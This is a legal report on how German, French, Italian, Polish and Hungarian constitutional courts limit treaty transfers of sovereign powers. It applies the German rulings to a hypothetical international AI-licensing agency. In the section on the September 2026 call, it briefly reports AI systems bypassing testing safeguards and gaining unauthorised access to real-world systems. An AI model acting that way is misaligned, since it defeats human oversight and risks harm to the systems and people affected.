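# European constitutional courts' limits on transferring sovereign powers to international bodies

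## Background: treaties, constitutions and the courts that compare them

Constitutional limits on the transfer of sovereign powers determine how much public authority a state may hand to an international body, and on what terms. A state transfers sovereign powers when it agrees by treaty to let such a body exercise authority that previously only the state could exercise on its territory. Membership of the European Union is the largest example. An EU regulation binds a farmer in Bavaria or a bank in Milan without any further act by the German or Italian parliament, an outcome known as direct effect on private parties. Most treaties do not transfer sovereign powers. They oblige the state to do something, and the state does it through its own laws and officials.

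Italy's constitution of 1948 and Germany's Basic Law of 1949 both allowed the state to transfer sovereign powers to international bodies before the European Community existed. Neither text set detailed limits on these transfers, so judges have worked out the limits case by case. The Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, which can annul German statutes, has produced the most elaborate case law. The Italian, French, Polish and Hungarian courts have set their own limits, based on different texts and through very different procedures.

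### From signature to ratification

In Germany, the federal government negotiates and signs treaties, but signing an important treaty does not yet bind the state. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the basic rules for treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

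The government then sends the text to parliament with a short bill. Both the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the sixteen Länder (federal states), vote on the bill. Members can approve or reject the treaty but cannot amend it, because the signatories have already agreed on the wording. If the bill passes, it becomes the approval act. The Federal President signs the act and then the instrument of ratification, which German diplomats deposit with the government or organisation that keeps the treaty. Germany is bound towards the other states only after this deposit and once enough of them have ratified the treaty for it to enter into force.

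The approval act authorises the President to ratify the treaty and gives the treaty force inside Germany, with the rank of an ordinary federal statute. The constitutional court in Karlsruhe has no authority over the international agreement itself, but it can review the approval act because the act is a German statute, and a statute that conflicts with the Basic Law is void. If the court annuls the act, the President may not ratify the treaty. In 2020 the court annulled Germany's first approval act for the Unified Patent Court, a joint court for patent disputes. Rulings that newspapers describe as being "on the Lisbon Treaty" or another treaty are usually, in formal terms, rulings on a German statute a few lines long.

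The French parliament passes a statute to authorise the ratification of important treaties. Once France has ratified and published a treaty, the treaty ranks above statutes, provided the other parties apply it too. In Italy, the law that authorises ratification normally also contains an order giving the treaty domestic effect, and a judge can later call that order into question.

### Four articles of the Basic Law

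Under the general rule in Article 59(2), a treaty needs the legislature's consent, given by statute, if it regulates Germany's political relations or touches matters on which the federal parliament legislates. The rule applies to alliances and tax treaties as well as to treaties that create a new international authority.

Article 24(1) of Germany's Basic Law allows the Federation to transfer sovereign powers to international institutions by statute. It dates from 1949 and was the constitutional basis for German membership of the European Communities for four decades. It is still the first provision to consider when the transfer is to a body outside the EU.

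Article 23 became the basis for transfers to the EU in 1992, when Germany was preparing to ratify the Maastricht Treaty. It permits them with the Bundesrat's consent if the Union respects democracy, the rule of law and federal principles, and protects fundamental rights to a standard broadly comparable to Germany's. The majority parliament needs depends on which article applies and how far-reaching the transfer is.

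Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, known as the eternity clause, puts certain principles beyond constitutional amendment by any majority: human dignity, democracy, the rule of law, the social and federal character of the state, and the Länder's share in legislation. Its drafters had in mind how the Weimar constitution had been dismantled through measures passed in legal form. The clause also limits treaties, because parliament cannot give away by treaty what it cannot remove by amending the constitution. The Federal Constitutional Court calls this protected core "constitutional identity".

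### How a case reaches each court

None of these courts can take up a treaty on its own initiative. Someone with standing has to bring it forward, and who has standing varies greatly from court to court.

Germany is unusual in that a single voter can challenge a treaty that transfers sovereign powers. Anyone who claims that public authority has violated their basic rights may lodge a constitutional complaint. Ordinarily the complainant must show that the measure affects them personally, at present and directly, which a treaty on monetary policy or patent courts seldom does. Voters get round this difficulty by relying on Article 38, which on its face guarantees only that elections to the Bundestag are general, direct, free, equal and secret. Since its Maastricht judgment of 1993, however, the court has held that the right to vote includes a right to elect a parliament with meaningful powers.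 If parliament gives away so much that the Bundestag has little left to decide, every voter's right is affected and every voter may complain. Critics object that this in effect allows any citizen to challenge a statute, which German procedure otherwise excludes. The objection has some force, since more than 30,000 people joined one complaint against the euro rescue fund in 2012. The court has nonetheless continued to allow such complaints, and most of the leading German cases were brought this way.

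The second German route is a dispute between state organs. The Bundestag, a parliamentary group within it, an individual member or the federal government can ask the court to find that another organ has infringed their rights under the Basic Law. A parliamentary group may assert the Bundestag's rights even against the majority's wishes, so a minority that has lost the vote on a treaty can still take the matter to the court, as the Left party's group did over the Lisbon Treaty. If the application succeeds, the court declares that an organ acted unconstitutionally, but it does not annul the statute. It can do that on a voter's complaint, or on an application for review by the federal government, a Land government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members.

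French citizens have no comparable way to challenge a treaty before ratification. Under Article 54 of the 1958 constitution, the President, the Prime Minister, the president of either chamber, or sixty deputies or sixty senators may refer a treaty to the Constitutional Council. The Council considers, among other things, whether the treaty affects the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty. If it finds a conflict, parliament may not authorise ratification until the constitution has been amended, either by parliament or by referendum. This makes joining politically harder but does not rule it out, and France has amended its constitution several times to ratify treaties, including those of Maastricht and Lisbon.

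In Italy, a constitutional challenge to a treaty normally starts in an ordinary court. A judge who must apply a treaty rule and doubts that the constitution allows it suspends the case and refers the question to the Constitutional Court. The doubt must be serious, and the answer must matter to the case. A challenge therefore depends on a real dispute between parties, and it tends to arrive years after ratification, when the rule has already harmed someone.

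In Poland and Hungary, political bodies play the leading role in bringing cases. In Poland the President, the Prime Minister, fifty deputies or thirty senators, among others, can ask the Constitutional Tribunal to test a treaty against the constitution, even if the treaty has harmed no one. The President may also do so before ratifying it. In Hungary the government or the ombudsman, among others, can ask the Constitutional Court to interpret the Fundamental Law, the constitution in force since 2012, without challenging a particular statute. Ordinary courts and individuals can also bring cases in both countries through separate procedures, but the prominent sovereignty cases came from political applicants. These applicants choose both the question and the timing. A government already in conflict with an international body can therefore ask for a ruling against it, which it could not arrange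 through a German voter or an Italian judge.

### Review before ratification and review afterwards

Before ratification, the treaty does not bind the state, so other states have no legal complaint if the court objects. The government can then seek a constitutional amendment, reopen negotiations, attach a reservation where the treaty allows one, or stay out. For this reason, the German court accepts complaints against an approval act as soon as both chambers have voted, without waiting for the President's signature. The President usually holds back ratification while a serious case is pending, as Horst Köhler did with the Lisbon Treaty from 2008 until the court ruled in summer 2009. If a President refuses to wait, the court can issue an interim injunction.

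After ratification, the same objection has far more serious consequences. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from invoking its internal law to excuse a breach of a treaty. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a manifest violation of a fundamentally important rule about who may conclude treaties, but states have rarely invoked it successfully. If a court strikes down an approval act at this stage, the government therefore has conflicting duties under domestic and international law until the state leaves the treaty or changes its constitution.

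Courts can also review the decisions an international body takes once it is at work, which no member of parliament had seen when voting on the treaty. A national court cannot annul such a decision, which remains valid for the other members. But the German Constitutional Court claims the power to hold that the decision has no force in Germany and to forbid German authorities to help carry it out. It may do so if it finds that the body has exceeded the powers transferred to it (ultra vires review) or that the decision touches constitutional identity (identity review).

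The French, Italian and German courts review treaties at different stages. French review under Article 54 takes place before ratification and cannot be used to challenge a treaty already in force. Italian review takes place almost entirely after ratification, while the German court reviews treaties both before and after. A government designing a new international body therefore has to satisfy the French and German courts at the outset, and may face challenges in the German and Italian courts for as long as the body exists.

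### The September 2026 call

In 2026 heads of government began to ask for an international institution to oversee artificial intelligence. On 21 September the Finnish President, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before deployment and to independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds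 are crossed".

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Vienna body whose inspectors check on nuclear material, according to Anews. The comparison suggests inspectors, but the text has little detail on inspections. As Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds; governments would have to negotiate all of that.

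The signatories include German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, and the prime ministers of Canada, Spain, the Netherlands and Australia. The Finnish president's page of 21 September lists 22 people, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. They represent 20 countries and the Commission, though press reports commonly give 21 countries. No Italian, Polish or Hungarian leader is on the list.

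France's position is less clear. No French leaders are on the list of 21 September, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted France among the absent AI powers, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. On 24 September, ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) still reported that France had not signed, and suggested that Paris might prefer to lead its own initiative. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports that nine more countries then joined but does not name them, so it is uncertain whether France was one of them.

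French President Emmanuel Macron argued for an international AI organisation when he met Pope Leo XIV, according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*. France also signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", a separate declaration by six governments and ten AI companies, described in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The two texts have similar names and are easy to confuse.

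The initiative has not yet produced a draft treaty. Leaders from 31 countries attended an online follow-up meeting in late October, and experts from interested states are to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to initiate a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Merz's signature did not require an approval act, because a political statement creates no legal duty. A treaty that set up an institution with binding powers would require one, and once both chambers had voted on the act, any German voter could try to challenge it in the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe.

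### The example agency

No international agency has the power to inspect data centres or license AI training, and the call for one leaves almost every design question open. Testing the constitutional limits requires a more definite design, so this report assumes that a treaty outside the EU framework creates an agency with five powers, referred to here as the example agency.

1. It sets technical standards, for instance on how developers test a model and secure it against theft.
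2. It inspects data centres and developers on the territory of its members, at 48 hours' notice.
3. It licenses training runs above 10^26 operations. A training run is the computation that produces a model. The agency's decision binds the developer directly, so that a company in Munich or Paris which receives a refusal may not start the run, whatever its own government thinks.
4. Its technical board can lower that threshold by vote, without a new treaty and without a fresh decision by any national parliament.
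5. It levies contributions on its member states.

The 10^26 figure counts the total arithmetical operations in a run. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take a little over three months to reach it. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same number to decide which models it covers, while the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at a tenth of it. If the board cut the threshold by a factor of ten, the same cluster would need a licence for a run of about ten days, and each further cut would shorten that tenfold. Each cut would also bring smaller companies and university groups within the agency's reach.

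The first two powers give concrete form to the standards and verification that the signatories asked for in September. The other three go well beyond the signatories' text, which provides for states to meet when a threshold is crossed but contains nothing about licences, a board that can move the threshold, or compulsory contributions.

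## What counts as a transfer of sovereign powers, and what majority it needs

Germany can take on some international commitments without a vote in parliament, some by ordinary statute, and some only with the approval of two-thirds of each chamber. The approval required depends heavily on whether the commitment transfers sovereign powers. The Basic Law does not define that term, so judges use the definition from *Eurocontrol I* (1981), a dispute over air-traffic charges. The Federal Constitutional Court held that a state transfers sovereign powers when it withdraws its exclusive claim to govern on its own territory and allows law from another source to apply there directly.

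An ordinary treaty duty leaves that exclusive claim intact. Suppose Germany promises other states that it will halve the emissions of its power stations. The promise may be hard to escape, but a power station's operator has nothing new to obey until the German parliament enacts a limit and a German authority enforces it. If the treaty instead lets a commission abroad set the limit for each plant, and the operator must obey the commission's decision as it stands, Germany is no longer the only public authority over that plant and has transferred sovereign powers. The cost of a commitment does not determine whether it transfers such powers. The treaty on the European Stability Mechanism, the euro rescue fund, makes Germany liable for very large sums but transferred no sovereign powers, as the Federal Constitutional Court noted in *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 13 February 2020*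 (2020), its first decision on the Unified Patent Court.

Parliament can veto ordinary treaties but has little other power over them. In *Pershing II and Cruise Missile . . . Decision II* (1984), the Federal Constitutional Court explained that the Bundestag cannot make the government open or break off negotiations, or conclude a treaty that the Bundestag has already approved. The general rule in Article 59(2) also covers only treaties. German governments have recognised foreign states, claimed a continental shelf and denounced treaties by unilateral declaration, without asking for a statute. The court defended this division of labour by arguing that the government has the staff and speed to react to events abroad, and that it too has a democratic mandate.

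Article 24(1) is stricter because it requires a statutory basis for every transfer, however minor the subject, even where the government acts by unilateral declaration.

### Charges and staff at Eurocontrol

Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Benelux countries created Eurocontrol, an air-traffic organisation based in Brussels, through a convention concluded in 1960. They made it responsible for air-traffic services above 7,500 metres and allowed it to set charges for these services and collect them from users. Each state kept control of its lower airspace. In 1970 the members agreed that Eurocontrol would also collect the charges for the lower airspace, so that an airline would receive a single bill for each flight, payable in Brussels.

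Air tourism companies challenged the charges and argued that German courts, not only Belgian ones, had to hear the dispute. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed their complaints in June 1981. To reach that decision, it had to examine whether Germany had transferred sovereign powers to Eurocontrol and had done so properly.

The court held that Eurocontrol exercised public authority when it charged airlines for its services. The charges were binding, only Eurocontrol could levy them, and it set the rates unilaterally under legal rules. The court gave no weight to the private-law form of Eurocontrol's dealings with the airlines.

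The lower airspace raised a harder problem, because the Bundestag had never passed an approval act for the 1970 agreements. The transport minister had put the charges into effect by order. The court held that a minister's order cannot transfer sovereign powers, because Article 24(1) requires a transfer "by" a law and not merely "on the basis of" one. It read the words this strictly because a transfer rearranges powers that the constitution has distributed, and is therefore in substance a constitutional amendment. It also reasoned that the receiving body may act directly on people in Germany, although it is not directly subject to the Basic Law or to the decisive influence of the German legislature.

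The companies still lost because, in the court's view, the 1962 statute approving the original convention already covered the extra charges. International organisations develop in many small steps, and parliament need not pass a new act for each one if the founding treaty laid down the future course precisely enough. An essential change to the agreed programme does need a new act. For changes between these two, the court held that the more technical a new power is, and the more it merely helps the organisation do its existing work, the less it needs its own statute. Collecting one bill instead of two was a technical addition, and parliament had also amended the Air Traffic Act in 1970 with this arrangement in view. The court left open whether Germany would have needed a new act to give Eurocontrol control of the traffic itself in the lower airspace.

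The introduction to a reprint, *Der Beschluß des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 23. Juni 1981 zu Fragen des Rechtsschutzes* (1982), described the order as important far beyond the individual aviation case, especially for the relationship between European Community law and German law.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Eurocontrol II* (November 1981) concerned a programmer in Eurocontrol's Karlsruhe office who was appointed for five years in 1974 and sued in 1979 to keep his job. The lower courts refused to hear the case because Eurocontrol's staff rules assigned such disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva. The Constitutional Court upheld that result. It expressed "serious doubts" about whether an organisation's power over its own staff involves a transfer of sovereign powers at all, but did not have to decide the question. The doubt follows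 from the definition, because a transfer takes away an exclusive claim that the state had, and Germany arguably never had one over the internal staff rules of an organisation that several states created together.

A power that looks internal can still count as a transferred sovereign power. In its 2020 patent court order, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court counted an administrative committee's power to change the new court's statute and rules of procedure among the law-making powers that Germany was transferring. Unlike staff rules, rules of procedure bind everyone who has to litigate before the court.

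### Missiles that addressed no citizen

Eurocontrol billed companies directly, but it was less clear whether a state also transfers sovereign powers when the international body gives no orders to anyone inside the country. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered that question in a case about nuclear missiles. In December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers decided to deploy new American medium-range missiles. In November 1983 the German government gave its final consent to stationing Pershing II and cruise missiles with nuclear warheads in Germany, without a specific statute. The parliamentary group of the Greens brought a dispute between state organs, arguing that the government had bypassed the Bundestag.

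In *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984), the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished permission to station missiles in Germany from the power to use them. Permission to station them transferred nothing, because it took away no exclusive right and left German authority over territory and citizens unchanged. The court did find a transfer in the power to use them, because the President of the United States would authorise a launch and NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe would command it. As long as its consent was in force, Germany alone could no longer determine whether anyone fired these weapons from its soil, and to that extent it had given up its exclusive authority.

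The court held that a transfer need not be irrevocable or affect individuals directly. It is enough that German consent forms an essential legal basis for the power if anyone exercises it. The government had denied that its consent was a transfer, and the court accepted that several features of the arrangement seemed to support this view but held that none ruled out a transfer. NATO gave no orders to German residents, Germany could revoke its consent, and the power would matter only in a future war. Germany also had no veto over a launch, only a right to be consulted, which could lapse in an emergency.

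A further obstacle was that Article 24(1) permits transfers to international organisations, not to foreign states, and the US President had the power to authorise a launch. The court reasoned that Germany had consented to the missiles only as NATO weapons, so the President would act as a special organ of NATO. This reading is strained, because in an extreme case he could act without consulting his allies. But without it, the government's consent would have had no basis in Article 24(1).

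Direct effect on private parties is thus a strong sign of a transfer but not a requirement for one. This makes it hard to tell in advance what counts as a transfer. The German government regarded the decision on use as part of the deployment, and had not noticed that it was transferring powers rather than merely granting permission. A government that accepts an international body's veto over something only the state could previously decide should expect this to be treated as a transfer too, even if the body never acts directly on private parties.

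### When a treaty body outgrows its consent

The Greens lost because the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had already passed the necessary statutes in 1955, when it approved Germany's accession to NATO and the presence of allied forces. The North Atlantic Treaty does not mention a power to launch missiles from German soil. The court applied the Eurocontrol rule and asked whether the treaty had set out the alliance's future course precisely enough. It considered it sufficient that the members had promised in the treaty to develop their capacity to resist armed attack, and that the papers before the Bundestag in 1955 referred to integrated forces under a joint command. Weapons, threats and strategies change quickly, and a treaty that tried to fix them in detail would soon be obsolete. Even if the missiles added a new strategic dimension, as the Greens claimed, NATO was still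 the defensive alliance whose programme parliament had approved.

Three years later the Federal Constitutional Court (1987) applied the same standard to chemical weapons that the allies kept in Germany as a deterrent, and again found that they stayed within the programme.

NATO leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept at their Washington summit in April 1999, adding crisis operations outside members' territory to the alliance's existing task of collective defence. That October the parliamentary group of the PDS, a left-wing party, asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe to find that the government should have sought the Bundestag's approval for the Concept, according to Blätter's *Karlsruhe und das neue Strategische Konzept der NATO*. The group argued in effect that NATO's members had rewritten the North Atlantic Treaty without calling it a new treaty.

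The Federal Constitutional Court (2001) dismissed the application because the Concept was not a treaty, either in form or by implication, and so needed no approval act. The leaders had declared that the alliance's purpose and nature were unchanged, and they were spelling out a treaty whose terms had been open from the start. But the court also held that the government violates the Bundestag's rights if it helps to develop a treaty system outside parliament's authorisation, and that the alliance may not turn away from preserving peace, the purpose laid down in Article 24(2).

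Article 24(2) separately allows Germany to join systems of collective security and accept restrictions of its sovereign powers. Since the Federal Constitutional Court's *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994), it has also been the basis for duties that typically come with membership, such as taking part in operations abroad. In 1984 the court had left open whether NATO was such a system.

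Critics of the 2001 judgment objected more to the reasoning than to the result. According to *Quo Vadis Democratic Control*, an article in the German Law Journal, the Bundestag would have even less say over foreign affairs if the court extended the reasoning to other subjects. The worry is understandable, because governments can change an organisation's tasks substantially by consensus, and parliament gets no vote under Article 59(2) unless they use a treaty. The Federal Constitutional Court (2007) later rejected as unfounded another claim that the alliance had moved beyond its statutory framework, this time through the international force in Afghanistan.

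The limit exists, but in these four rulings over 23 years the court never found that NATO had crossed it. It is uncertain how much of this leeway the court would give a body that regulates companies, because it justified the leeway by the special nature of defence, where adversaries react and delay is dangerous. A technology regulator could make a similar argument, because technology also changes faster than treaties do. However, the Eurocontrol order is the closer precedent for powers over private parties, and there the court excused parliament from a new vote only for a narrow technical addition.

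### Two doors, two majorities

In its Eurocontrol order, the court described every transfer as a constitutional amendment in substance, yet it accepted an ordinary statute, which the Bundestag can pass by a simple majority of the votes cast. Amending the text of the Basic Law, by contrast, has always required two-thirds of the Bundestag's full membership and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat.

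Article 23 closed this gap for European integration in 1992, but Article 24(1) stayed as it was. Under Article 23, every transfer needs the Bundesrat's consent, and a transfer that amends or supplements the Basic Law in substance, or makes such changes possible, also needs two-thirds majorities in both chambers. The federal government had proposed a narrower reading of this clause, which both chambers rejected.

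| Commitment | Provision of the Basic Law | What parliament must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on political relations or matters of federal legislation, without a transfer | Article 59(2) | Ordinary statute |
| Transfer to a body without close ties to the EU | Article 24(1) | Ordinary statute |
| Transfer to the EU or a closely tied body that an earlier two-thirds vote already covers | Article 23(1), second sentence | Statute with the Bundesrat's consent |
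| Transfer to the EU or a closely tied body that changes the Basic Law in substance or makes this possible | Article 23(1), third sentence | Two-thirds of the Bundestag's members and of the Bundesrat's votes |

Scholars have long disagreed about how to tell the last two rows apart, and the Federal Constitutional Court found "a myriad of different views" when it surveyed the literature in 2020. Under the prevailing view, every act of European integration that transfers sovereign powers with direct legal consequences in Germany changes the constitution in substance, so it normally needs a two-thirds majority. Others want to weigh the consequences for the constitutional order in each case.

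The court took a position close to the prevailing view. Giving a new power to the EU or a closely tied body generally requires a two-thirds majority, because that body is not bound by German fundamental rights and its later development is hard to foresee. This applies especially where the transfer displaces the legislative powers of the Federation or the Länder, or hands over tasks that the Basic Law assigns to German authorities or courts. The exception is a power that the EU's agreed programme already anticipates and that rests on an authorisation which an earlier two-thirds majority approved.

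### The Unified Patent Court

The case that produced these rules concerned an agreement on a common court for European patent disputes, which 25 EU states signed in February 2013. The court would rule on patent infringement and validity in place of national courts. It could also order inspections of premises and the seizure of assets, and its decisions would be enforceable in every participating state. The agreement could enter into force only after at least 13 states, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, had ratified it.

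The Bundestag voted on the approval act on 10 March 2017. About 35 members were present, and all voted in favour. A two-thirds majority of the full membership would have required around 420 votes. Nobody asked for a quorum check, and the President of the Bundestag did not announce a qualified majority. On 31 March Ingve Björn Stjerna, a lawyer from Düsseldorf, lodged a constitutional complaint. Three days later the Federal President told the court that he would not sign the act while the case was pending, and ratification stopped for almost three years. In the meantime Hungary's Constitutional Court also found against the agreement, on other grounds.

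In its order of 13 February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the approval act void by five votes to three. It first had to establish that Article 23 applied, because the patent court was not an EU institution and the agreement was not EU law. The judges asked whether the treaty supplemented the EU's programme of integration or was otherwise closely tied to it, which they decided by an overall assessment. Signs of such a tie include a basis in the EU treaties or in EU legislation, EU institutions driving or taking part in the project, membership restricted to the EU and its member states, and a purpose closely connected to a field in which the EU has powers. A particularly strong sign is that states chose a separate treaty because they could not find the necessary majorities inside the EU.

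The patent agreement had nearly all of these features. The EU treaties provided for a transfer of patent disputes to the Court of Justice, but the member states had never reached the required unanimity, so they made the agreement instead. Only EU members could join. The new court had to apply EU law and give it precedence, and the EU's patent regulations could not take effect until the agreement did. The judges reasoned that if such a treaty fell outside Article 23, governments could avoid the stricter procedure by setting up bodies closely tied to the EU but formally outside it.

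Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the act approving the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court needed a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag, where only 35 members had voted for it. The Basic Law entrusts judicial power to German courts, so a treaty that moves cases to an international court and excludes the German ones changes the constitution in substance.

A majority of the judges held that a single voter could challenge an approval act passed without the required majority. They relied on the court's broad reading of the right to vote, from which it derived a right to be subject only to public authority that citizens can legitimise and influence. Parliament can reverse a constitutional amendment if it has the votes, but it cannot unilaterally take back a power that it has given to an international body. If the approval act lacks the required majority, it is void and transfers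 nothing, and everything the body later does in Germany is ultra vires. Each voter may therefore insist that parliament follow the prescribed procedure before the transfer takes place. The court called this formal transfer review and added it to identity review and ultra vires review. It did not extend this review to Stjerna's other complaints, about the status of the judges, fundamental rights and breaches of EU law, and held them inadmissible.

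Justices König, Langenfeld and Maidowski dissented, and would have dismissed the whole complaint as inadmissible. In their view, the right to vote protects the substance of democracy by guarding against the Bundestag being left with little to decide and against foreign authorities exercising powers they were never given. Here the Bundestag had debated and approved a transfer it was entitled to make, and its only error was to approve it without the required majority. They argued that letting any voter complain about that would further expand citizens' ability to challenge statutes. They also cited a 2014 judgment on the euro rescue fund, in which the same Senate had held that the two-thirds rule generally gives voters no individual right. (The majority replied that the rescue fund had involved no transfer.) Parliament could correct such an error by voting again, and a company facing enforcement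 of a patent judgment could still challenge the act in an ordinary case. Their main practical concern was that parliament would start to seek a two-thirds majority for almost every step of integration as a precaution, which would let a minority block measures that the constitution allows a simple majority to pass.

It is hard to say that voters had lost their influence over a treaty that no member present in the chamber opposed. But it is not obvious who else would have raised the defect in time, since the government and every member present supported the treaty. A litigant could have raised it years later, but by then the patent court would have decided many cases and the damage would have been far greater. The majority's argument is strongest on timing, while the dissenters are more convincing on the right to vote itself, on which much of the majority's reasoning depends.

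The Bundestag passed a second approval act on 26 November 2020, with well over the 473 votes it needed out of 709, and the Bundesrat followed on 18 December. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 23 June 2021* (2021) records two new complaints, one from Stjerna and the other from an individual, a company and an association. The complainants asked for a preliminary injunction to stop ratification. Because the act now had the required majority, they had to object to the content of the agreement. One of their objections had some support in the 2020 order, where the judges had seen indications that giving EU law unconditional precedence before the patent court might conflict with the eternity clause. The Constitutional Court nevertheless refused the injunction, because the complainants had not shown in enough detail that the agreement could violate their rights. Germany completed its ratification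 in February 2023. The patent court opened on 1 June 2023, more than ten years after the signing and without the United Kingdom, which had withdrawn.

### Bodies outside the EU

On the orthodox view, an ordinary statute under Article 24(1) is enough to transfer powers to a worldwide organisation with no particular link to the EU. The 2020 dissenters said so explicitly. The majority also described Article 23 as deliberately stricter than the rule for other international cooperation. As formulated, formal transfer review likewise applies only within Article 23.

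Such a body might still need a two-thirds majority for either of two reasons. The first is close ties to the EU. The example agency's treaty would be open to states everywhere, and the agency would not be a substitute for a failed EU plan, so two of the weightier signs of such ties would be missing. But the EU already regulates AI models, and the President of the Commission signed the call of September 2026. If the negotiators also gave the Commission a role in the agency's work, or if EU legislation made the agency's licence a condition for selling a model in Europe, the overall assessment could favour applying Article 23. This is an inference from the Constitutional Court's criteria in the patent court case, which it developed for a purely European treaty.

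The other route is to argue that a sufficiently deep transfer needs two-thirds whichever article it falls under. This is more ambitious and less likely to succeed. The court's reasons for demanding two-thirds are not specific to the EU. A global regulator, like the patent court, is not bound by German fundamental rights, and a power to refuse licences to German companies takes over work that the Basic Law assigns to German authorities. In its Eurocontrol order, the court also described every transfer under Article 24(1) as a constitutional amendment in substance, and it left room for cases that would need a formal amendment as well. However, the two-thirds requirement appears in Article 23 and not in Article 24(1), and the 1992 reform left the older provision unchanged. A treaty with a workable exit clause would also weaken the argument that the power is lost for good. The court has not decided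 the point, and the academic dispute that it described in 2020 concerns the reach of the two-thirds rule within Article 23.

A cautious government would probably seek a two-thirds majority anyway, because an act passed by a simple majority would be void if a voter persuaded the judges that the treaty belonged under Article 23. Such a ruling delayed the patent court by more than three years, although hardly anyone in parliament had objected to it. For a contested treaty, however, requiring two-thirds would let a third of the members block what Article 24(1) may well allow a simple majority to approve.

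## Democratic legitimation: the Maastricht judgment and independent bodies

The German parliament cannot transfer all of its powers, even by a unanimous vote. In its Maastricht judgment of 12 October 1993, the Federal Constitutional Court derived from the eternity clause how much power parliament must keep and how precisely it must define the powers it transfers. The court has since applied this reasoning to bank supervisors and to the committees of a trade agreement.

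### The complaint against the Maastricht Treaty

The Maastricht Treaty founded the European Union, gave the European Community new powers in fields such as education, health and consumer protection, and set a timetable for a single currency. The Bundestag passed the approval act in December 1992 with 543 of 568 votes, and the Bundesrat agreed unanimously. According to König (1994), in *Das Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Vertrag von Maastricht*, the complainants were Manfred Brunner, who had run the office of a German European Commissioner, and four Green members of the European Parliament. The Green members demanded a referendum, but the court held their complaints inadmissible.

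Brunner relied on estimates by two Commission members that Community law determined almost 80 per cent of the rules in economic law and prompted almost half of all German statutes. He argued that under the new treaty, Germans would elect a parliament with little left to decide. The court rejected his other complaints as inadmissible and examined only this one.

*BVerfGE 89, 155* (1993), the official report of the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, explains why the right to vote in Article 38 entitles citizens to a parliament with meaningful powers. By voting, citizens help to legitimise state power and gain some influence over its use. Even a free and equal vote achieves neither if the elected parliament has no power.

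The right does not freeze parliament's powers as they stand. The eternity clause requires that the exercise of public authority be traceable to the people and that those who exercise it answer to them. The judges required a sufficient overall level of legitimation, but no particular form for this link. They also accepted that other states may outvote Germany in an international body. They reasoned that if democracy required unanimity throughout, no democratic state could ever join such a body, although Articles 23 and 24 plainly allow Germany to do so. Parliament legitimises later majority decisions when it passes the approval act.

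The EU's authority rests mainly on the national parliaments, with the European Parliament in a supporting role. If the EU took over most public tasks, national elections would decide too little to legitimise its actions. The Bundestag must therefore keep "functions and powers of substantial importance", in the English wording of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Press Release No. 39/1993 of 12 October 1993*.

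The judges never said how substantial the Bundestag's remaining powers must be. They did not test Brunner's percentages or propose a measure of their own, and found only that the treaty had "not yet" emptied the Bundestag's powers. This makes the requirement hard to use against any single treaty. Giving an agency one narrow task will rarely leave a parliament with too little to do, even if the agency's decisions are severe.

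### A programme that parliament can answer for

The court's next requirement, which is much easier to apply to a small body, is that the approval act and the treaty define the powers and the intended programme of integration clearly enough for parliament to know what it is transferring. Otherwise, parliament could not answer to voters for the transfer. An act that left this open would be a blanket authorisation and would violate the right to vote. The requirement is not confined to European integration, because the judges took it from the Eurocontrol and missile rulings, which both concerned organisations outside the EU.

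A treaty need not be as precise as a German statute, because the government has to agree its wording with other states. Parliament need only be able to foresee the duties of membership and, in particular, what the body will be able to do directly inside Germany. As in the Eurocontrol case, an essential change to the programme needs a new act. The court also claimed the power to check whether a body has gone beyond the programme without such an act, which is the basis of ultra vires review.

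The planned monetary union shows how much later development a definite programme can allow. The treaty set out three stages and fixed criteria on inflation, deficits, interest rates and exchange rates that countries had to meet to enter the third. National leaders would decide on entry by qualified majority, by 1999 at the latest. Brunner saw this as an automatic process that parliament could no longer control. The judges disagreed, because a majority could settle disputes about whether a country met the criteria but could not relax them. They also read the 1999 date as a target rather than an enforceable deadline, and noted the finance minister's written assurance that the government would seek the Bundestag's support before the final stage.

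By the same reasoning, a board that votes on whether a training run exceeds a threshold fixed in the treaty is more likely to survive constitutional review than a board that can change the threshold. This is an inference, since the court was considering a currency and a vote among governments rather than among technical experts.

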